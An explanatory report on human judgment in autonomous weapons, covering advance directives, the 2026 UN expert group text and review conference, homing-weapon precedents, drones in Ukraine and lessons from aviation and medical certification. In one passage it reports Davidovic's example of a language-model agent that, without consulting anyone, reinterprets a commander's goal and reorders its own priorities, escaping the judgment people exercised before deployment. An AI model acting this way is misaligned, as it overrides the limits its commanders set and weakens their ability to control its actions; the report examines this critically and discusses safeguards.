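Devitt wants decision-makers and experts to work out together which actions are acceptable, when they are under no time pressure. Her main reason is time. Autonomous systems may act too fast for anyone to follow, and she argues that training can speed up habitual responses but not careful deliberation. Other systems, such as an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean, act so slowly that an operator's attention would drift.

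They would first have to learn how the system behaves. Devitt calls this stage advance control planning, and it continues through development, training, simulation, exercises, trials and experience in the theater of war. Simulators could slow down a fast system so that people can examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they can compare its behavior with human decisions at a normal pace. The resulting directive would be explicit, like a contract, and lawyers could compare it with what the system did after an incident.

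Devitt proposes a method and does not specify the legal requirements, prohibitions or operational limits that a directive should contain. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to meet the legal and ethical concerns. An invented directive for the four munitions shows what drafters would have to work out:

| Foreseen situation | Instruction | Who or what would notice |
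|---|---|---|
| The two sides agree to a ceasefire | Recall every munition | Headquarters, which sends the order by radio |
| The radio link fails for 15 minutes | Fly to an empty field and disable the warhead | The munition's own clock |
| A known civilian radar switches on | Do not attack sources at listed locations | The munition, from its position |
| Displaced families camp beside an enemy radar | Stop searching that sector | A reconnaissance crew, if one is there |
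| Anything else | Break off the attack | Possibly nobody |

The right-hand column matters as much as the instructions. The fourth instruction has no effect unless someone has sent a reconnaissance crew. The fifth is a sensible-looking default that the munition cannot follow, because the munition cannot recognize a situation the drafters did not foresee. Limits on time and area still work in that situation because they do not depend on anyone noticing the change.

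The medical model also fits badly in one respect, because a patient who writes a directive about her own treatment bears the consequences herself, while a commander's directive affects people who never agreed to it. However carefully the commander deliberates, her authority to risk their lives has to come from the law of war.

Such directives assume that software will apply instructions as written. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this may not hold for agents built on large language models, which can interpret a goal, break it into smaller goals and reorder them when the situation changes. In her example, a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", and without asking anyone, the agent sets its own priorities for surveillance, threats and interceptions and reorders them when a new radar track appears. She concludes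 that human judgment exercised before deployment has little effect on the parts of an operation that such agents run.

Davidovic writes mainly about software that combines battlefield data and manages operations, and she acknowledges it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. But the Pentagon promised agents for battle management in its January 2026 AI strategy, and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let commanders tell autonomous vehicles what to do in plain language, including the constraints and timing.

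Engineers could enforce some limits with a device separate from the agent. The device can compare the time with a deadline, compare the munition's position with a boundary, or count strikes, and disable the warhead if a limit is passed, whatever the agent has concluded. A limit on target type is harder to enforce this way, because identifying something as an enemy radar may depend on the agent's interpretation of the data.

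### What the UN expert group agreed

The UN expert group's 2023 report had already recommended that states restrict a system's target types and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's report of September 4, 2026, quoted by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention.

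The terms on judgment and limits are in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group three days before adoption, lists what the draft of that paragraph contained:

- oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful;
- limits on use, for example on the kind of target, the area, the duration, the scale and how often the weapon may engage;
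- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

The second item covers all four limits in the invented case. The third would address part of Davidovic's worry, because an agent could not give itself a new target or a wider area.

Earlier drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2025 the United States objected that the term was new and not required by existing law, and opposed combining judgment and control in one standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures that help implement them. Limits on time and area are such measures, and the US directive already requires weapons to stay within them, which may be why they were less contentious than the general phrase.

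Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach the word "human" to both judgment and control. On the last day, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" in the text, according to the United Nations automatic transcript, and the chair used much the same phrase when he presented the report a week later. If that is the adopted wording, it does not, read literally, require the control to be human. The official document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the source to use for quoting the paragraph.

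Turkey also stated for the record that the paragraph permits autonomous functions within mission parameters a person authorized earlier, and does not require constant direct human control. This comes close to endorsing advance authorization, but it is one state's reading. Turkey added that the text creates no new legal obligations.

By then the text had lost some of its content. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records Switzerland and Austria, with a day and a half left, calling the chair's revised draft a minimum basis for going further. The ICRC had objected in its August working paper that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had.

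Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also omits references to predictability and reliability. A commander can rely on a six-hour limit only if the munition dependably stops after six hours, so the omission weakens the limits too. Presenting the report, the chair described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement does not ensure reliability, because a person can understand that a weapon often fails.

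### The November 2026 conference

The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 and ended early on Saturday morning. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but did not commit themselves to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WFTV. According to A News, the expert group will draw up the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

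Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty at once. Campaign groups, including Human Rights Watch, wanted a one-year mandate. At least 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, sought a strict timetable for binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia had said in September that the group should remain a forum for discussion and that each state should decide for itself how to control its weapons.

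Estimates of support for binding rules vary because they count different things. In October, 163 states supported the General Assembly committee's resolution, which called for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Only seven sponsored the proposal in Geneva.

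The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours on the last night arguing over a few words, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Some observers and former military officials argue that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s when they could not get a ban by consensus. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would not need the consent of Russia, the United States or Israel, but it would bind them only if they joined.

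## Launching weapons that find the target themselves

Since the Second World War, armed forces have used weapons that steer themselves to a target after launch, so any instrument that states agree on will have to deal with them. A captain could not call back an early homing torpedo, yet few people would say he fired it without judgment. Defenders of advance authorization can cite this as a precedent and argue that if the captain's judgment at launch was enough, a commander's should be enough when she launches a loitering munition.

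The German Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 meters after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) note that submarine crews fired it at enemy ships they had already found, rather than sending it into the open ocean to search, and the microphones corrected the aim. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that weapons which home in on a target a person has chosen raise no substantially new issues. They add that such weapons have given people more control over war, because an air force that can hit one building no longer has to carpet-bomb a city.

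Weapons that search for their own targets have a much shorter record. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found only one loitering munition of this kind in service, Israel's Harpy. In the 1980s the United States had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that could search for ships, but withdrew it in the 1990s. It also developed loitering munitions to attack tanks and radars but never deployed them. The long history of homing weapons is good evidence about launches at a chosen target but only weak evidence about launches without one.

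The boundary has also moved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes how the US military automated more steps of an attack over several decades as computers became smaller. If each weapon is the precedent for the next, a series of small extensions can end in a weapon that nobody would have accepted at the start.

### What the person launching knows

The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder, locks onto its target before launch. The gunner places a cursor over the target and the launch unit passes the target to the missile, according to the maker, Lockheed Martin. The missile then guides itself while the gunner takes cover. It takes about five seconds to travel one kilometer and about 15 to travel two, so the gunner has seen the vehicle and its surroundings moments before impact.

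Homing missiles generally can't be recalled. Scharre compared them to an attack dog that police send after a suspect, as Lipton (2023) reported in The New York Times. In both cases, a person has chosen the specific target. A loitering munition that finds its own target instead searches an area over time and attacks whatever matches the type of target it was programmed to look for.

Other missiles lock on after launch, usually because the target is too far away for their own sensors when the crew fires. A fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on radar data, the aircraft's height and speed, and whether it answers an electronic signal that friendly aircraft would answer. The missile flies to a point in the sky, turns on its sensor and attacks whatever fits its parameters. The pilot has to time and aim the shot so that only the target is there.

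Britain's Brimstone missile can search more widely. In one mode, a crew fires it at vehicles beyond the aircraft's line of sight and it searches a preset "kill box" with its own radar, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Mulholland (2006), a Royal Air Force squadron leader, listed the launch data in his briefing *Brimstone* as a target position, the distances at which the missile starts and stops searching, and the distance at which it destroys itself. The missile is supersonic, so it would cover 20 kilometers in about a minute or less.

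Brimstone crews can also fire several missiles at once. In a column attack, each missile engages a different vehicle according to its place in the line. In an area attack, three to twelve missiles generate separate search areas from one target position. The crew may know from reconnaissance that a column of tanks is on a certain road, but not which tank each missile will hit or whether a bus has joined the column. In the RAF's evaluation trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit, which is a good result but doesn't show how often a missile would attack a bus in the column.

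The people who launch a Harpy know the least about what their weapon will hit. They know that it will search a wide area and attack radars of a certain kind, and hours may pass before it finds one. Some other radar-homing weapons are much more like the Javelin. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains that the HARM, an American missile, attacks the same sort of air-defense radar, but a person directs it at a target and it has only a short flight in which to find it. Much of the Harpy's military value comes from its ability to look for radars that nobody has located, so it is most useful to a commander when she knows least about what it will hit.

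Defenders of the precedent can answer that pilots already fire without knowing everything that is at the target. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* notes that nobody controls a radar-homing missile after launch and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and calls this the status quo. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the problem began with AI. But the pilot fires at a radar that he believes is in a particular place, so somebody could have checked that place for a school. In the invented case, nobody could check where the munitions would strike, because nobody knew the locations at launch.

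### What the Pentagon counts as selecting a target

The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. By this definition, the Javelin gunner has finished selecting when he puts the cursor on a tank, and the missile only steers toward it. A missile can therefore be semi-autonomous even if no one can control it at any point in its flight.

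The reasoning is weaker for missiles that lock on after launch. They qualify only through the crew's procedures, which must "maximize the probability" that the sensor finds only the selected targets, and the directive sets no minimum for that probability. A crew could follow the best available procedure and still face a one-in-three chance that the sensor will also pick up another vehicle. Officials would then have to decide whether that procedure is good enough.

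A weapon's classification also depends on whether the crew has selected a specific target group. If US forces fired a Brimstone into a kill box, the missile would be semi-autonomous if the crew had selected a particular column that reconnaissance had found there, but the same missile with the same settings would be an autonomous weapon if the crew only expected enemy vehicles to pass through. The difference would lie in what the crew knew and intended, so inspecting the missile would not reveal it. If the crew guided the missile by laser instead, the directive would probably not apply, because the Department excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser-guided ones as an example.

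### The formation that scatters

Noah Tan's case in Just Security, the tank formation that scatters after a sighting 20 minutes old, tests how long a group stays specific. If a tank can drive at 30 kilometers an hour in any direction, the area in which it might be grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it:

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest the tank could be | Area it could be in |
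|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 125 m | 0.05 km² |
| 1 minute | 500 m | 0.8 km² |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 707 km² |

The speed is an assumption, and real tanks would probably stop at the nearest good cover. But the commander doesn't know where that is. She decided to attack a formation in one field, but the search now covers an area comparable to the 400 square kilometers in the invented radar mission.

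If the drones can tell the twelve tanks she selected from any others, one could reasonably read "group" to mean that those tanks remain selected wherever they go, so the launch decision still covers each of them. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that weapons might one day recognize an individual vehicle by its unique signature. A drone that can't do this is looking for any tank of that kind in the area, and under the Department's definition, a type of target is not a specific group.

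The commander might reply that any other enemy tank nearby would also be a lawful target, and she would often be right. But she would then be justifying the strike by the class of object and the area, as the commander with the radar munitions does. She would have used the drones as autonomous weapons, so they would need the directive's senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied.

Even if the drones recognized their targets perfectly, the surroundings could change. Suppose the commander estimated the civilian harm from bombing the formation in an open field, and six of the twelve tanks then drove into a village. The drones could still find exactly the tanks she selected, but her estimate would no longer hold for those six. Tan also writes that if the swarm broke the law while hunting individual tanks, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original attack would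 be held responsible.

He asks the Pentagon to clarify such borderline cases. It could do so by making a selection expire after a stated time, or once the group leaves the place where the operator selected it. Engineers could also have the drones check whether the formation still exists, for instance by attacking only if at least eight tanks stand within 500 meters of one another. Otherwise they would break off or ask for a new decision. The rule would keep the attack within what the commander decided, but some missions would fail because of it, and an enemy who worked out the rule would scatter whenever drones approached.

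### When judgment at launch is enough

The precedent is strongest under four conditions, each of which guards against a different failure: the person launching knows the target, the time to impact is short, the weapon searches a small area, and the scene is unlikely to change.

| Condition removed | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known target | A Harpy searching where nobody has located a radar | No person has judged the object it strikes, so the launch depends on the target profile |
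| Short interval | Drones sent after tanks last seen 20 minutes earlier | The decision relies on old information |
| Small search area | A Brimstone with a kill box several kilometers long | The missile can reach vehicles the crew never considered |
| Stable scene | A Javelin fired at a truck on a busy street | The target is right, but the estimate of harm may already be wrong |

The conditions can partly make up for one another. A cruise missile may fly for several hours to fixed coordinates, and its operators can't see the target just before impact. Scharre and Horowitz write that the operators rely on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the risk to civilians there. A long flight may matter little if the target is a bunker inside a guarded base, because the bunker doesn't move and civilians don't wander in. The same flight time could be decisive if the target is a railway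 station. Newer Tomahawks have a radio link that lets operators redirect them in flight, which helps if someone is watching the station.

Armed forces even use weapons without a known target in one well-established role, automatic defense against incoming missiles and rockets. At least 30 countries have these systems or are developing them. The weapons attack easily recognized objects at short range, and their operators are close by. The operators may be too late to stop the first wrong shot, but they can shut the system down before it fires many more.

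Such defenses are a poor precedent for the hypothetical radar mission, which lacks all four conditions and has no operator watching. The commander could restore some of those conditions if reconnaissance had already located four enemy radars. She could assign each munition a small box around one radar, launch soon after the sighting, and have someone check the boxes for homes. The munitions would then miss any radar that had left its box, and she could no longer use them to find radars she didn't know about.

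### Homing without a radio link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone. In the most common remedy, the operator flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and software then follows the vehicle and steers the drone into it if the link fails. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, about as long as a Javelin takes to travel two kilometers. As long as the software doesn't switch to a different vehicle, it extends the operator's choice by a few seconds, which fits the precedent well.

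CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. The evidence of greater autonomy is much weaker. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* warns that people abuse "autonomous" as a buzzword, and Just Security notes that defense companies often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, Operation Spiderweb, is not in dispute, but the role of its software is less certain. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software could identify and prioritize targets and adjust a drone's path after it lost the signal. This account is secondhand, and it doesn't establish how many drones finished their attacks without a link. Even if it is accurate, the operation stays fairly close to the precedent, because people had picked out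 the target groups and the targets were aircraft parked on known military airfields, which would not move in the last few seconds of an attack.

Russia's V2U would be a much larger departure if, as reported, it can find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, which Russia deployed in February 2025. CSIS gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Early in its paper, it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

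The uncertainty comes partly from the limits of the evidence. Investigators can recover a wrecked drone and find a camera and a processor powerful enough to recognize vehicles. From these parts they can judge what the drone might have been able to do, but not whether an operator had marked the target before the link failed. Ukrainian intelligence also has an interest in presenting the threat as serious. It is reasonable to conclude that Russia is trying to field drones that choose their own targets, and that public evidence of how often they have done so is poor. The gas station strike in Zaporizhzhia is less extreme, since people reportedly chose the place.

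A 2021 United Nations report on Libya raised the same difficulty. It described forces using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

### Weapons held back only by orders

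Some weapons, such as Anduril's Altius, can do more on their own than their users allow. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a milder case. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link to their operators, who flew them most of the way and gave up control only in the final dive. An order not to use a capability can preserve a person's judgment as long as everyone follows it.

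Brimstone's history shows that such a restriction can be useful and that someone could easily remove it. Britain designed the missile during the Cold War to attack armored formations, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. In May 2008 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for an upgrade that would keep a person involved and reduce the risk of collateral damage, Army Technology reports. The missile was first used in operations in 2009, in wars where civilians and fighters were often close together. Britain had accepted a missile that searched for vehicles on its own in one setting, but wanted more human control before using it in another. This weakens any claim that a homing weapon accepted in one war will be accepted in the next.

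The upgrade kept the older fire-and-forget mode. MBDA's brochure *Brimstone* (2018) offers it alongside a mode with an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". If a crew may use only the mode with an operator in the loop, that restriction comes from its orders, and new orders could lift it overnight without any change to the missile.

US policy offers some protection against this. A commander needs approval for such a change, and Department guidance must require officials to document, before formal development and again before fielding, why a weapon is exempt from the senior review. Just Security has found no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly said that it hasn't deployed one. The absence of reports is better evidence that the United States has not deployed such weapons than the directive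 is, since the directive permits them after review.

These safeguards will be hardest to maintain when a force is losing soldiers and its drones are being jammed. CSIS estimates that one strike by a small piloted drone requires three to six people. When jamming cuts the link, a drone that has to wait for its operator is useless, while one that can choose its own target may still hit something. A commander with such a drone will be under heavy pressure to lift the restriction on its choosing targets. The authorization should name the person who may do so and specify what drones already in the air must do when the link fails.

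## Testing and certifying before use: what aviation and medicine show

The commander of the radar mission relies on numbers she did not produce, such as the testers' estimate that a munition has a 2 percent chance of attacking a civilian radar. Airline passengers and patients rely on similar numbers. Before an airliner enters service or a new medical device goes on sale, officials study evidence about how it will perform in future cases and make a single decision about whether to allow them all. Regulators have worked this way for decades, and their record shows what makes a judgment made in advance dependable.

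### Failure rates in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a system safety assessment from any company seeking approval for a new airliner. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the FAA's rules, describes this as a structured process for finding the risks in a design and showing that it meets the safety requirements. Engineers work out how each system could fail, including by acting when it shouldn't. They put each failure in one of five classes, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The encyclopedia entry *AC 25.1309-1* summarizes the FAA guidance on this scale.

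| Class | Typical effect | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May occur during each airplane's life |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope, a few people may die | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion flight hours |

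A catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all airplanes of one type, according to the training company Sassofia's (2024) account of the matching European guidance.

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a target accident rate among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could kill people, each may contribute only a hundredth of that rate.

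Weapons officials could do the same. Suppose they accepted one wrongful strike in 100 missions, and engineers found ten ways such a strike could happen, such as a false match, a navigation error or a timer that fails to stop the search. Each could then be allowed in at most one mission in 1,000.

Aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is estimated to be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) warned that one kind of safeguard is seldom adequate and that designers usually need two or more.

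### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, a device that detects this damage from photographs of the eye. Staff in a family doctor's office take the photographs, and the software reports that the patient either has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or does not and should return in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, so software makes the finding in each case, as it does in an autonomous weapon.

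Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the clearance in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, at ten primary care sites. The device's operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received a few hours of training. An independent reading center in Wisconsin judged each patient from separate, more detailed images, and the researchers compared its answers with the software's.

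The device produced a result for 819 patients with a usable comparison. It detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, or 87 percent, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, or 90 percent. Both figures beat the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85 and 82.5 percent. The software gave no result for 33 other patients because their pictures were not good enough. Withholding a result is the equivalent of a weapon breaking off an attack.

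The FDA cleared the device only for use with a particular camera, in adults 22 or older who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with the eye disease. Doctors should not use it for pregnant patients or for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

These restrictions matter because a device's accuracy in one group of patients may not hold in another, and because even at the same accuracy, a smaller share of its positive results will be correct where the disease is rarer. In the trial, nearly a quarter of the patients had the disease, and 73 percent of positive results were correct. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients of whom only 50 had it, the device would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others, so fewer than a third of its positive results would be correct. Similarly, if the enemy switched off most of its radars, a larger share of the munitions' detections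 would be false.

The device missed one sick patient in eight, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an airliner's controls. The FDA could accept it because many people with diabetes never get the recommended eye examination, patients who test negative should return within a year, and a specialist examines those who test positive. A munition that makes a false match destroys what it found, and nobody checks the match before the harm occurs. The error rate officials should accept therefore depends on what happens after an error, and a wrongful strike is much closer to an air crash than to an unnecessary visit to a specialist.

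### How many trials it takes

If a munition flies past civilian radars in testing and attacks none, testers still can't conclude that it never will. If its true error rate were 2 percent, its chance of passing *n* civilian radars in a row without attacking one would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 149 radars. After 149 trials with no errors, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent.

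Testers would need 2,995 trials without an error to show an error rate below 0.1 percent. An aircraft maker would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

If even one error occurs, the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 2 percent rises to 236. A small number of trials can establish very little. Even if all 22 Brimstone missiles in the Royal Air Force's evaluation had hit, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 13 percent.

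The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the weapon will meet. If all 149 radars were the same model, testers would have learned a lot about that model and almost nothing about other models. Engineers can make trials cheaper by recording signals and playing them to the munition's receiver thousands of times in a laboratory. But this tests only the recorded signals, and whoever writes the test plan, a person or an AI model, determines what the result can show.

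### Judging how a system was built

In its 1988 guidance, the FAA required manufacturers to show compliance mainly by analysis, since nobody can fly 3 billion test hours. Manufacturers reach very low failure rates by combining parts. If a system fails only when two independent units fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can check each unit's failure rate with about 300,000 hours of failure-free running, spread over many test benches.

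This works only if the units are independent and both are working. If both depend on the same faulty sensor, the second adds nothing. A backup can also fail unnoticed, leaving the airplane flying on one unit for months. The FAA found that such hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents, and that its rules had not kept airplanes prone to them from being certified. From September 2024, applicants must limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The munitions' self-disabling mechanism could also fail unnoticed. It does not act until the sixth hour, so a commander could launch a munition with a dead timer and learn of the fault only when the munition kept searching.

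Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it can stay hidden until particular circumstances occur, and trials may never produce them. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Aviation authorities therefore also examine how developers wrote the software. DO-178C, an industry standard, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and requires someone other than the author to do the checking for 30 of them.

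One objective requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the result. If a munition's code allowed an attack only when the signal matched, the position was inside the boundary and the time had not run out, testers would need at least four cases, one in which all three conditions held and one for each condition failing alone. Engineers can do this for a boundary or a timer. A program trained to recognize tanks from photographs has no line of code that describes a tank, so they can't trace how it reaches a result in the same way and have to rely more heavily on trials.

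The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that some emergency evacuation equipment is exempt from the probability requirement because so many things can lead to an evacuation that no one can calculate a meaningful probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Attacks on a battlefield vary at least as much, so a sensible certifier might put less effort into a single error rate for the whole mission and insist on features such as a separate device that disables the warhead at the boundary.

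In 1982 the FAA wrote that findings of compliance rest on the technical judgment of its pilots and engineers, and that analysis should supplement that judgment but not replace it. The FAA also described its 2024 guidance as a supplement to engineering and operational judgment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the airplane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In October 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the airplane crashed off Indonesia. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

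The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The engineers assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. That classification allowed Boeing to let the software act on a single sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have forbidden that design.

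The NTSB found that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions to the software in a simulator, it did not reproduce the sensor fault, which would also have set off several other alarms. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic.

The FAA lets some employees of a manufacturer do certification work on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development Boeing had also made the plane's flight-control software more powerful, so that it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6 and could act at low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and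 the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. The software did not appear in the pilots' manuals.

This was mutual deferral on a large scale. Boeing's engineers relied on pilots to catch a malfunction, the FAA relied on Boeing to report anything important, and the pilots relied on manuals that did not mention the software. Everyone later in the process relied on the original classification, and Boeing did not disclose the test result that contradicted it.

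The FAA was also slow to use its power to stop flights. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already warned pilots about the fault, and it let the airplanes fly while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months, after many other countries had grounded it.

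Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot, and airlines had to train pilots on it in simulators. In December 2020 Congress passed a certification law that called for clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA revised its guidance in 2024, partly to carry out that law. The NTSB had asked the FAA in 2014, after battery fires on another Boeing model, to make sure that applicants identified and justified their assumptions about new technology, but the guidance appeared only after the two crashes.

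A weapons program could make the same error of classification. Engineers might class a false match as a wasted munition, which would be accurate if the munition hit an empty truck but not if it killed an airport's radar crew. They might also assume that an operator would call off any bad attack. A reviewer should therefore first check what the program assumed about people, and whether anyone tested those assumptions on operators who were tired, busy and hearing several alarms.

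### What weapon reviewers lack

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons and determine whether their use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends largely on test results. The protocol doesn't require states to use an outside reviewer or publish their findings.

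| What civil regimes rely on | Airliners | The eye test | The four munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded setting | Mapped routes, known runways | Stated patients, one camera | 400 square kilometers of enemy territory |
| An independent regulator | FAA | FDA | Officials of the same department |
| Incident reports | Flight recorders, public investigations | Makers must report serious injuries | Often nobody can reach the site |
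| Power to ground or recall | The FAA can stop flights | The FDA can order recalls | The department can stop launches, but not recall a munition without a link |
| A trained professional | Pilots on board | A specialist examines positive cases | Nobody after launch |

Aviation's failure rates also leave out deliberate attempts to cause a failure. The outside events in a safety assessment include gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage, according to Sassofia (2023), although separate rules cover security. An enemy looks for whatever makes a weapon fail and then causes it as often as possible. A munition could pass 2,995 trials with no errors and still have one weakness, such as a decoy signal that sends it toward a nearby civilian radar. The enemy could transmit that signal every night, even if it never occurred in the trials. An error rate measured in trials therefore predicts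 performance in war only until the enemy finds the weakness. The directive's tests against adaptive opponents help only if the testers think of the enemy's methods before the enemy uses them.

Military secrecy prevents much of the learning that makes flying safe. After an air crash, investigators publish what they found and every airline can act on it. A military has good reasons not to publish how its weapons fail, because an enemy would use the information. Often it also lacks the evidence, because the munition destroys itself when it hits, usually in territory its owners do not control. A commander who sees an enemy radar go silent may never learn that another munition hit a weather station.

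In the United States, the people who build, test, legally review and approve an autonomous weapon all answer to the secretary of defense. The independent testing director is somewhat more removed because he also reports to Congress, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered his office cut to 46 people. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already have a similar conflict of interest because they test their own weapons, but this command's purpose would be to get such systems into use.

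Two officials leading the Pentagon's autonomous warfare effort wrote in October that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" will determine which systems it buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat tests a system against the most adaptive opponent, a real enemy. But unless someone investigates, combat shows much more clearly how many enemy vehicles a drone destroyed than how many civilian vehicles it hit.

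The military has its own hazard scale, Military Standard 882E, which the US directive applies to these weapons. It classes hazards by severity and probability and requires the most rigorous checks for software that acts autonomously and could kill. Unlike the FAA's scale, it lets a sufficiently senior official accept a high remaining risk. That is reasonable in war, where refusing a weapon can also lead to deaths, but the official belongs to the organization that wants the weapon.

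The Department of Defense also has its under secretary for research and engineering oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. No such threshold appears to be public. If the department set one for false matches, a commander could check whether the evidence for her munitions met it.

### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

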